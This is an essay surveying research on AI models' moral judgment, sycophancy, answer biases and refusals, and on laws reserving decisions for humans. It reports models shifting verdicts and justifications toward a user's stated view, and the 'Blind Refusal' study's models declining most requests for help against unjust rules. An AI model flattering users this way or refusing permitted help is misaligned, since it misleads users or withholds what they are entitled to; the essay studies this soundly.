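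A 2026 Google DeepMind roadmap in *Nature*, by Julia Haas and colleagues, makes a similar proposal. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), which Haas also worked on, takes from it the idea that a competent model must reach acceptable verdicts for appropriate moral reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites its call to test how moral decisions respond to a range of moral and nonmoral factors. One way to do this without an answer key is to change a single detail of a case and check whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

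### Finding what matters in a written case

Lazar's group first compared models with people in spring 2025, using twelve written cases. Both had to identify the morally relevant facts, connect them to reasons, build an argument and reach a conclusion. Judges who didn't know who had written each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. But the models tended to do worse when the researchers added a lot of irrelevant detail to the cases.

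The group then ran a larger test on 1,000 cases, selected from more than 4,000 it had generated automatically. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers had added distractions, such as a surrounding chat transcript. The models picked out much the same features both times, although a very small model became very confused. Lazar concludes that models are now better at this task than people, including philosophers, and that the task looks more or less solved for written cases.

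There is better evidence that models match people here than that they beat them. As Lazar describes it, the larger test compared each model's answers with its own earlier answers, so it shows that distractions don't disrupt the models' answers, but not that the models notice more than a philosopher would. The comparison with people involved only twelve cases. Lazar also worries that an answer's length and style can sway human judges, and critics have raised the same concern about other blind ratings of AI advice.

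Another test, MoReBench, comes closer to having an answer key. Philosophers wrote detailed scoring rubrics for 1,000 cases. A rubric for the laptop case might award points for mentioning that you made a promise and for addressing whether your uncle is relying on it, whichever answer the model gave. The best models scored about 60 to 70 percent. No people took the test, so it is hard to say whether that is a poor result.

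Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore asked models to write the rubrics, using the same instructions the philosophers had been given. The models now scored as high as 89 percent. Their rubrics also had fewer ambiguous criteria than the philosophers' rubrics, and the models' original scores improved when the researchers removed the ambiguities from the human rubrics. Lazar infers that moral competence in single written cases is "either solved or solvable".

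The result suggests that the 60 to 70 percent figure understated what the models could do. But a model that can list what a good answer should contain when told to may still leave some of it out when someone simply asks about a laptop. Real situations also don't come with clear written descriptions. Lazar's group has begun testing models on 190 short video clips, filmed from the point of view of someone in the scene, but doesn't yet draw firm conclusions about how well the models do.

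A model could also handle every case sensibly and still have views that don't fit together. To test for this, Lazar and two colleagues wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the last. A ladder might run from curing one patient of a disease to curing a million. The researchers had models choose between each step and some unrelated statement, 20 times. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose higher steps more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, while a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot scored 10 percent. (The essay defines the score as the share of violations, but a higher score must mean fewer of them.) Lazar thinks this coherence matters most from here on, since current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question.

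### Agreeing with the user

If a model can justify either side, it may pick the one the user favors. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*. To measure it, Tennant and colleagues simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas from MoReBench. Half of the dilemmas were everyday problems, and the other half were problems that an AI agent might face. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and then asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample of answers, its rating was identical to the human raters' 86 percent of the time.

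In some conversations, the user also said near the start whether they thought they should take the action. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale's length. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. In individual dilemmas, though, the shift could reach 1.5 points, enough to turn a firm no into a fairly firm yes.

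The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. After users stated a view, the models more often used language that justified it, such as wording that would let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. The models whose verdicts shifted most did this most. Someone who asks for reasons to check their own opinion may therefore get reasons fitted to that opinion.

Some of this movement could be legitimate. If you say that you lean toward keeping your promise to your uncle, you reveal something about your values, and a good friend might take that into account. Tennant and colleagues accept that an adviser has to understand a person's preferences, but they think it should still offer the best arguments available, not just those that support the answer the person prefers.

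Steady answers aren't always better, either. The researchers also checked whether models changed their answers when the user raised a relevant new consideration. Irrelevant remarks about the weather didn't change any model's answers, while relevant considerations moved them by as much as 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the least, by at most 0.40 points. In the dilemmas about AI agents, a new reason in favor of an action moved it by only 0.15 points. Its resistance to the user's opinion may partly reflect a general tendency not to change its answers.

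How much a model changes its answer also depends on how far the other view is from its own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then reminded each model of its answer and showed it a persuasive argument for a different one. When the answer argued for was at most two points away, the models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward it on average. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way and hardly ever adopted it exactly. A similar experiment with factual questions showed no clear pattern of this kind.

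Since the models were responding to arguments, some of these changes may have been justified. But if the pattern carries over to ordinary conversations, chatbots will resist people with outrageous plans but accommodate someone who is mildly tempted to break a promise. Wang and Koch also found that a view had more influence when they presented it as the model's own earlier judgment. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models held out against a majority but gave in to a unanimous group, much as people did in Asch's experiments.

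### The order of the reasons and the form of the question

The order in which users present their reasons can change a model's recommendation, though it should not. When Tennant and colleagues' scripted user gave both reasons in one message, reversing them made no significant difference. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one, and reversing the order flipped the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24 percent of cases.

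The researchers could not repeat the conversations many times, so some of these flips may be chance variation in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. But chance would not explain why the model consistently favored the later reason. A person who mentions the promise first and the extra $100 afterward may get different advice from someone who tells the same story in the opposite order.

A question's form can also affect the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models favor inaction in moral dilemmas more than people do, and that most of them lean toward answering "no". Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of selling the laptop online and when asked whether it opposes the sale.

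Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the causes of such contradictions in 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 dilemmas. Each pair of opposite questions yields two numbers. Let p₊ be how often the model favors an action when "yes" is the answer in its favor, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" is:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 30 percent of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 90 percent of the time. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favor of the action. Its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model disapproved, and one who asked only the second would conclude the opposite.

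The bias can have several sources, so Huang also varied which option came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias, at −0.91. Most of that (−0.70) was a bias toward the word "no", and the rest was toward whichever option came last. Turning on reasoning removed most of the bias.

GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the same measure when it answered without reasoning (−0.08). But with neutral labels it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42), approving when asked whether it approved and opposing when asked whether it opposed. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar tendency, while Claude Opus 5 showed almost no bias at its maximum reasoning setting. Current models therefore don't share a simple bias toward "no", and no single correction would work for all of them.

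These biases matter most when a program or a researcher requires a one-word answer. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words. Two other models read these statements and agreed on the decision 99.3 percent of the time. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' earlier numerical ratings of the same options (median 0.87). People who write to a chatbot in ordinary sentences probably avoid much of this bias.

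Huang's results provide little evidence about the preference for inaction, because the scoring separates options that follow a moral rule from those that follow a cost-benefit calculation, regardless of which one involves acting.

### Keeping the rule

The models that Sauter and Schirmer tested mostly weren't utilitarian, although people expect AI advisers to be. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Across 302 similar dilemmas, 19 of 22 models leaned toward keeping the moral rule in more than half. At most companies, newer models did so more firmly than older ones. In cases like the hostage dilemma, keeping the rule also means not acting, so the results may partly reflect a preference for inaction.

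The researchers then rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or turn strangers into the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Unlike the order of two messages, these details arguably should affect the answer, so the shifts alone are not a sign of poor reasoning.

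Changing the details of a dilemma shifts models' answers differently from people's. Most models responded most strongly to benefits, whereas in a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect (12 points), followed by suffering (11 points) and benefits (8 points). The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the exact ranking may be unreliable. Still, a model can agree with people about a basic case and then disagree once the details change.

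### Recognizing a close call

A good adviser should also notice when a decision is too close to call. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine models, all now old, decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generally agreed with people when one patient had the better claim in every respect, but diverged from them when the considerations conflicted. People usually favored a younger patient over an older one but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a serious illness. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time.

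In 14 of these comparisons, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority choice. When the researchers put the same comparisons to each model 60 times, the corresponding figures were between 0.2 and 6.2 percent. The contrast is partly unfair to the models, because people differ from one another, and one person answering the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. But if many hospitals consulted the same model, nearly all of them would get the same answer, with no sign that thoughtful people disagree about it.

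Offering a coin flip is a better test because it lets a single respondent treat two claims as equal. People chose it in every kind of comparison, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Replacing the coin with an option such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

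Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The models learned to flip the coin, but usually in different cases from the people. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over three quarters of the cases where the person had.

Newer models also readily take sides. In Huang's free-text experiment, 97.5 percent of the answers committed to one course of action. But Huang told the models to state a decision, and they might hedge more with a user who only wanted to talk a problem through.

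### Declining to help people break bad rules

Models are far less forthcoming when the moral question is whether to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, with requests for help getting around a rule. In some of the 1,290 invented cases, the user faced an authority with no right to make the rule, such as a regime that censors journalists. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, a fair rule was unfairly applied, or the user had good reason to be an exception to a fair rule. A control group wanted to evade rules that were just.

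The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. They declined nearly 96 percent of the control requests, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. Part of the result is due to danger, since more than half of the cases about bad rules called for knowledge that someone else could use to do harm. In the remaining cases, the models helped with about 40 percent of the requests about bad rules and about 7 percent of the requests about just ones.

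A reply counted as a refusal here unless it contained advice that the user could follow to evade the rule. A sympathetic reply that explained how to file a complaint was therefore a refusal. The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 percent of their replies about bad rules, although GPT-5.4, which classified the replies, tended to find such discussion even where there was none. Many models evidently recognized the user's complaint but still withheld practical help.

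"Blind" is also too strong for some of these replies. GPT-5.4 classified about 70 percent of the unhelpful ones as mentioning a separate harm, such as the user's legal risk. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, but some caution is understandable. The researchers included only cases where the user's account made the injustice obvious, while a real chatbot cannot know whether the account is true.

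The differences between companies were large. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11 percent of the requests about bad rules, and reasoning before answering made no difference. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade good rules, so it was more permissive but no better at telling good rules from bad. Claude and Gemini were the best at telling them apart, though neither combined frequent help against bad rules with firm refusal to undermine good ones.

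Lazar blames OpenAI's Model Spec for making its models too deferential to authority. The rule against facilitating illicit behavior makes that plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the models' training, and the companies differ in many other ways. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions that products like ChatGPT add. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec and released GPT-5.6 and newer models, and its competitors have replaced their models too, so the ranking could be different today.

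## Is the public's wish a reason for an AI to defer?

Current models have faults as moral judges. Suppose those faults disappeared and a program made better parole decisions than a parole board, but most people still wanted the board to decide. Would their wish be a reason to leave the decision to the board?

Whether the public's wish is a reason for an AI to defer depends on why a widespread wish should count. It could be evidence that something is wrong with the program. Citizens might be entitled to choose who runs their institutions, even if they choose badly. The wish might matter only because people stop cooperating with a system they distrust. It could also be a mistake, in which case the sensible response is to correct it.

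### Evidence of a defect

People's objection to CompNet is evidence of a serious defect only if they are more likely to object when it has one. If most people would object either way, their objection is hardly evidence of the defect. Similarly, a smoke alarm that rings all day may be right that there is a fire, but nobody can learn that from the alarm.

Greater competence can reduce people's objections to a machine, but not reliably. HealthComp's better record persuaded people only when they compared it directly with a doctor's. Their opinions may also have a common source. Bigman and Gray introduce the fear of autonomous machines with HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from *The Terminator*. If many people got their idea of machines from these two films, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions independently.

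The objection is better evidence when it concerns things people know firsthand. Most adults have dealt with an automated phone line or had a form rejected for a reason nobody could explain. Most of Eriksson's participants expected AI to reduce accountability in asylum cases, and they may have been drawing on such experiences.

Widespread unease is at least a good reason to look for a defect. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) treat it as one in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They note that many people have strong intuitions against autonomous weapons, but that the philosophical arguments offered for those intuitions are often weak. They propose two arguments they consider better, neither of which depends on people disliking the weapons.

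### A say in shared decisions

People are entitled to a vote even when they are wrong. A town may keep its market square because the residents like it, and an engineer who can prove that a parking lot would serve them better still has no authority to build one. If parole decisions are like the square, citizens may reserve them for humans without showing that humans make them better.

The public's wish is a reason for an AI to defer only if the decision is the public's to make. Parole boards, asylum officers and armies act in the public's name, which gives the public a claim to choose who decides. It has no such claim over whether a woman tells her sister about an affair, or over whom she asks for advice. The public must also have made a decision, by a procedure in which opponents could argue and vote. Even then, a majority may not do whatever it likes to an individual, so a biased parole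 board would be unjust even if most voters wanted one.

The experiments don't show that the public has decided anything. Participants answered alone, about an invented prisoner, without learning what the committee cost or how often it was wrong. Louisiana's elected legislature, however, passed a law that lets TIGER rule out a parole hearing. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to keep machines out of parole because the people should rule, since the people's representatives chose to use one. They can still object that the law is unjust to Calvin Alexander, but that objection doesn't depend on who should rule.

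### The price of distrust

Even a baseless objection can cause harm. Patients who distrust HealthComp might avoid the hospital, and prisoners who think a score is rigged might see no point in taking classes. This is a reason to defer only if people change their behavior, not just their ratings of a vignette, and if leaving the decision to a human would prevent that change.

There is little evidence of either. Many people use chatbots for personal advice without trusting them much, and shoppers in Nyilasy's study were slightly more willing to buy from a company that used an AI to enforce its ethical rules. The attacks on self-driving cars in Arizona show that people can act on their distrust, but they followed a death, and a bad human decision can destroy trust too. People may also get used to a system that works. The risk of distrust is therefore a better argument for introducing a system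 slowly, with its results open to inspection, than for permanently reserving the decision for humans.

### Correcting a mistake

Bigman and Gray's comparison suggests that the objection to machines might resemble the fear of vaccines. If it does, the remedy is better information. This assumes that the objection rests on a false belief and that people would drop it once correctly informed. Part of the objection fits this assumption, since many people dropped it when they saw the two success rates side by side.

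The rest saw the same figures and still chose the doctor. Some may not have believed the figures. But a parent who wants to be able to face the person who made a fatal decision about her child isn't making a factual mistake, and no success rate would give her that.

Some ways of changing people's minds are also better than others. Publishing the system's success rate gives people something to check. Giving the system a tender voice and having it claim to have feelings, as one experiment did with HealthComp, would replace one possible mistake with another, the belief that the system has feelings. It also matters who measured the success rate, because a company that sells such a system has an obvious interest in calling its critics confused.

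### Weizenbaum's judge and therapist

Some arguments for reserving decisions would hold even if nobody had ever run a poll. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements back into questions. It dismayed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we ought not to give computers certain tasks even if they can do them. His examples include the work of judges and therapists. The argument runs roughly as follows:

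1. People understand one another partly because they have lived similar lives. Everyone has been a child, has a body that can be hurt and will die.
2. A computer has no such life, so its intelligence, however great, will remain alien to human concerns.
3. Some tasks call for one person to respect and understand another.
4. So we should not hand those tasks to computers, however good their output is.

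Building a better computer wouldn't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on the computer making mistakes. The argument's last step is doubtful, though, because it's unclear what a defendant loses by being sentenced by a computer if a judge would pass the same sentence.

Therapy patients may come partly to feel understood by another person, which is a plausible reason for an AI to defer. That reason is less convincing in criminal sentencing. A defendant needs a fair term and a judge who listens, and a judge from a comfortable suburb may understand little about his life. Even in therapy, someone who can't find or afford a human therapist might reasonably choose an AI program over no therapy.

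Weizenbaum's second argument was that because nobody knows how to make computers wise, we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Unlike his first, this argument depends on what computers can do, so it could stop applying if they improve.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues first argue that no list of rules can capture morality, and that applying even a good rule takes judgment, which they think a programmed weapon lacks. In 2015 it was natural to imagine such a weapon following rules that engineers had written. Today's language models don't work that way, and they are good at finding the relevant considerations in written cases, so this argument is now much weaker.

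Their second argument would apply even to a weapon that never chose a wrong target. They imagine a soldier who goes to war because he hates the enemy's race and wants to kill its members. He obeys every order and kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill. Something still seems wrong with sending him if someone else could go. Then they imagine a sociopath who kills the same people but is unmoved by any moral reason for or against it. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't take anything as a reason, so at best it does what a good soldier would do, but not because it is right.

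Hills's case against moral deference also starts from the value of acting for the right reasons. But Hills describes an ideal for a person's own life, and it is harder to see why a weapon or a hospital computer should meet it. A machine without good motives also lacks bad ones, such as the contempt that drives a racist soldier. The hospital's managers can have excellent reasons for installing HealthComp, such as wanting more children to walk again. Human institutions often have no single reason for what they do. Three parole board members may vote for release on three different grounds, and few people would think this wrongs the prisoner.

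It is also less clear whether a language model can act for a reason than it was for the weapons of 2015. A model can state reasons for a choice, but Snoswell and colleagues found no tests of whether those reasons produce the choice.

Purves and colleagues argue that their objection always counts against autonomous weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons make significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be a moral improvement on an ordinary one, even though only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill.

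### Being judged by a person

A related argument concerns how a decision treats the person being judged. Calvin Alexander got a letter instead of a parole hearing. At a hearing, the board members have to face the prisoner, listen, and risk changing their minds, which treats him as somebody who can give an account of himself.

Alexander's case raises several complaints, and only some of them need a human decision-maker to resolve. One is that nobody listened to him. A human board that automatically turned down everyone with his score would not have listened either, and a machine could be built to consider whatever a prisoner wanted to tell it. Another is that nothing he did in prison could change his score, which lawmakers could fix by choosing a score that takes conduct in prison into account.

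A machine can't offer judgment by an equal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror knows she could be a defendant next year, while a program will never stand trial, however accurate it is. This explains why people might want a human to decide criminal cases but not to calculate their taxes, without assuming that machines are cold or incompetent.

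But human judges can also treat people unequally. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions by different American officials. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Each applicant had a human judge, who could in principle have been a refugee too. It is hard to see how this respected the dignity of the applicants assigned to the first judge.

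Bail may be another case where human judgment leads to much worse outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on past cases in New York City. In a simulation, following the program could have cut missed court dates, which the paper counts as a kind of crime, by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to about 42 percent with no increase in missed dates. This is only a simulation, and the judges may have had aims that were not built into the program. But if the estimate is even half right, many people were jailed unnecessarily, and having a human hear their case did little to make up for it.

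### Two hundred operations

Suppose 1,000 patients like Jason each face a decision about a risky operation. Bigman and Gray told participants that a success rate is the share of decisions that turn out well. The doctors' decisions, with a 75 percent success rate, would turn out well for 750 patients, while HealthComp's, at 95 percent, would turn out well for 950. Reserving the decisions for doctors therefore means that 200 fewer patients have a good outcome.

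An objection based on performance has no force here, because the machine performs better. The rest have to outweigh 200 bad outcomes. One way to think about it is to treat a machine's decision as a harm in itself, which every patient suffers. Let *c* be the size of that harm and *g* the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. Reserving the decisions is worth it only if

1,000 × *c* > 200 × *g*, which means *c* > 0.2 × *g*

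So having a machine decide would have to be at least a fifth as bad for each patient as a failed operation. That is very hard to believe when failure means death or never walking again. If HealthComp's success rate were 76 percent, having it decide would only have to be more than a hundredth as bad as a failed operation, and a concern for dignity might well be enough. How much the objection can justify depends on how much better the machine is.

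The same calculation can account for distrust. Suppose some of the 1,000 patients avoid the hospital because it uses HealthComp, and all of them do badly as a result. The hospital would lose its whole advantage if about 210 stayed away. If half of those who stayed away recovered anyway, the number would be about 440.

Some people will reject this way of thinking. Convicting a defendant without a fair trial wrongs him even if he is guilty, and nobody would excuse it by adding up the benefits to others. Perhaps leaving a patient's treatment to a machine violates a right in the same way. But that right would belong to the patient, and patients can usually waive their rights. An adult may refuse an operation for a bad reason or for none, so she may surely refuse to let HealthComp decide about it. She may also prefer HealthComp, and it would be odd to overrule her to protect her dignity.

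Suppose the hospital let each of 1,000 patients choose, and 72 percent picked HealthComp, as Bigman and Gray's participants did. Of the 720 who chose HealthComp, 684 would do well, as would 210 of the 280 who chose a doctor, for a total of 894. Banning HealthComp would reduce the total to 750. The 144 patients who lost out would all be people who wanted HealthComp, while the strangers whose wishes led to the ban would lose nothing.

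In surgery, then, the patient's wish should normally count for much more than the public's. The public still has a legitimate interest in some side effects, for example if surgeons who never make these decisions can no longer make them when the system fails. Jason can't choose, because he is a child, and nobody can reach his parents. The decision should depend on his interests and what his parents would want, and a survey of strangers is a poor guide to either.

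Parole is different because a prisoner who could choose his judge would pick whichever was more lenient, and because his release also affects his victims and neighbors. No single person's wish can settle who should decide, so the public has to settle it, by a better method than a survey.

### What a law adds

Legislators who want to reserve decisions for humans must specify which decisions, who must make them and any exceptions. Opponents can argue against the bill, vote out its supporters and later repeal it. Once it passes, a person with a right to a human decision can sue to get one. Survey respondents don't have to do any of this, or choose between a human decision-maker and 200 good outcomes.

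Laws also give people who disagree a common rule to follow. Without a law, each hospital or software company would act on its own idea of what the public wants, and could pick the poll that suited it. So even people who think a law is mistaken have some reason to follow it. That doesn't make the law just, and Louisiana's parole board has to apply the TIGER rule no matter how unfair it is to Alexander.

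Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, authorized by law, or explicitly consented to by the person. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. (A separate directive has a similar rule for criminal justice.) Because people can consent to automated decisions, Article 22 mostly protects individual choice and doesn't impose the majority's taste on everyone.

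The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later described a draft by the member states that dropped the change. The member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position isn't law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing article still applies.

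The EU's AI Act goes further, but its human oversight requirements don't apply yet. For high-risk systems, which include many used in asylum, policing and the courts, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these requirements (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

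Other laws cover particular professions. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making independent therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling. The law doesn't cover religious counseling, peer support or self-help materials, so it reserves professional therapy for humans, but not every conversation about a personal problem. Since 1978, French law has prohibited judges from basing any assessment of someone's behavior on an automated personality profile. The 1978 law allowed administrators to use such a profile, as long as it wasn't the sole basis for their decision.

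A rule on autonomous weapons has widespread support, but there is no treaty. During a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention under which the countries met has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Even the declared wish of most governments, which carries much more weight than a poll, doesn't bind the countries that build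 the weapons.

### A human in name only

Organizations can satisfy many of these laws with very little human judgment. Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automation, an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each result. European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer thought about a case. Someone who has to approve 1,000 decisions in a forty-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each.

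The EU's highest court partly closed this gap in December 2023. A German company called SCHUFA computed scores predicting whether people would repay loans, and banks officially made the lending decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. The same reasoning would apply to the Louisiana board members who followed TIGER's score automatically while it was still advisory.

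American courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. A judge who always follows the score can comply by also giving another reason.

Better wording may not be enough, because people are often bad at supervising algorithms. Green (2022) examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Worse, nominal human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

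Real oversight can also make results worse, which lawmakers rarely mention. If a doctor overrides HealthComp in 100 of the 1,000 cases, the patients gain only if the doctor is right more often than the machine in those 100. A doctor who notices what the machine missed could raise the total above 950, but one who overrides it on a hunch will lower it. A legislature that reserves a decision for human judgment has to accept that humans will sometimes decide worse than the machine would. If it won't accept that, it would be more honest to let the machine decide and name an official to answer for the results.

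## When should a model refuse, leave the judgment to a person, or give reasons?

Laws like Virginia's govern officials who decide about other people. No law covers most of the moral questions that people type into a chatbot, so the company that trains the model has to choose how it should respond. Suppose you ask whether to keep your promise to sell your uncle the laptop or take the extra $100 online. A model could do any of the following:

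- **Refuse:** it replies that it doesn't discuss moral questions.
- **Defer without comment:** it replies that the decision is yours, and stops there.
- **Lay out considerations and defer:** it mentions the promise, your uncle's plans and what $100 means to you, but doesn't say which matters most.
- **Ask questions:** it asks what exactly you agreed, and what you would think if your uncle backed out.
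- **Give a verdict:** it tells you to keep the promise, explains why, and states how confident it is.

A refusal and a bare deferral can look alike, and neither helps you think. But a refusal treats the question as off limits, while a bare deferral only identifies whose question it is. A model can also combine the other three replies, for example by asking what you promised before giving a verdict.

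Stated confidence needs some explanation to be useful. Dickerson and colleagues list several reasons why people hesitate over moral dilemmas. The considerations may conflict, the options may be hard to tell apart morally, or people may be reluctant to decide what happens to someone else. If a model only gives a confidence of 60 percent, you can't tell what the doubt is about. It would help more to know that the answer depends on whether your uncle has already turned down another laptop.

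### The case for holding back

In a *Q & A* from Harvard's Ash Center, the researcher Sarah Hubbard argues that models should sometimes decline moral questions, and should at least recognize the ones that are too complex for them to advise on. Hubbard worries most about hidden values. In the study *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard and Andrei Stupu gave models dilemmas in which two values conflicted. The models described the decisions as difficult, but they chose the same option in 87 percent of the dilemmas.

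The difficulty may still have been real. A family judge might agonize over every custody case and still put the child's safety first each time. But a user who reads that a question is difficult will probably assume that the answer could have gone either way, when it rarely varies. If a model does answer, Hubbard wants it to explain the trade-offs and how much weight it gives each value.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, give a more general argument against treating a machine as an oracle:

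1. We can tell whether a machine's moral answers are right only by checking them against our own judgment.
2. Moral judgment gets weaker without practice.
3. If we let the machine do our moral thinking, we get less practice.
4. So the more we rely on the machine, the less able we are to notice its mistakes.

The second step is plausible, but it rests mostly on a comparison with other skills. The argument is also a reason to avoid making a habit of asking, and only a weak reason to refuse to answer one question about a laptop.

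On political questions, holding back usually means presenting both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much people like this approach, using 7,434 American participants and 20 issues that divide the public over values. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one AI reply about each. Some replies argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

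Participants' approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.75 when the reply took their side and just under 0.5 when it took the other side. Balanced replies averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, only a little below replies that took the participant's side. The drop was larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced reply than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. The study shows that people accept balanced replies, but because participants had no decision to make, it doesn't show that such replies help people decide.

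### How users react to refusals and hedges

People like refusals much less than balanced answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI's replies to 18 factual questions on subjects such as health and law. Some replies were true and some were deliberately false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but satisfaction with the false answers still averaged about 3 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.2 for a bare refusal.

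Giving a brief reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when the AI refused only twice. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only to 1.4, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

The researchers avoided politics and religion, and people may react differently when the question is moral. But in earlier work that Nahar and colleagues review, Pasch found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds much lower than standard replies. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of handling safety-related requests and found that users reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial help. How the model responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in users' judgments of what it should do, while the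 user's intent accounted for almost none.

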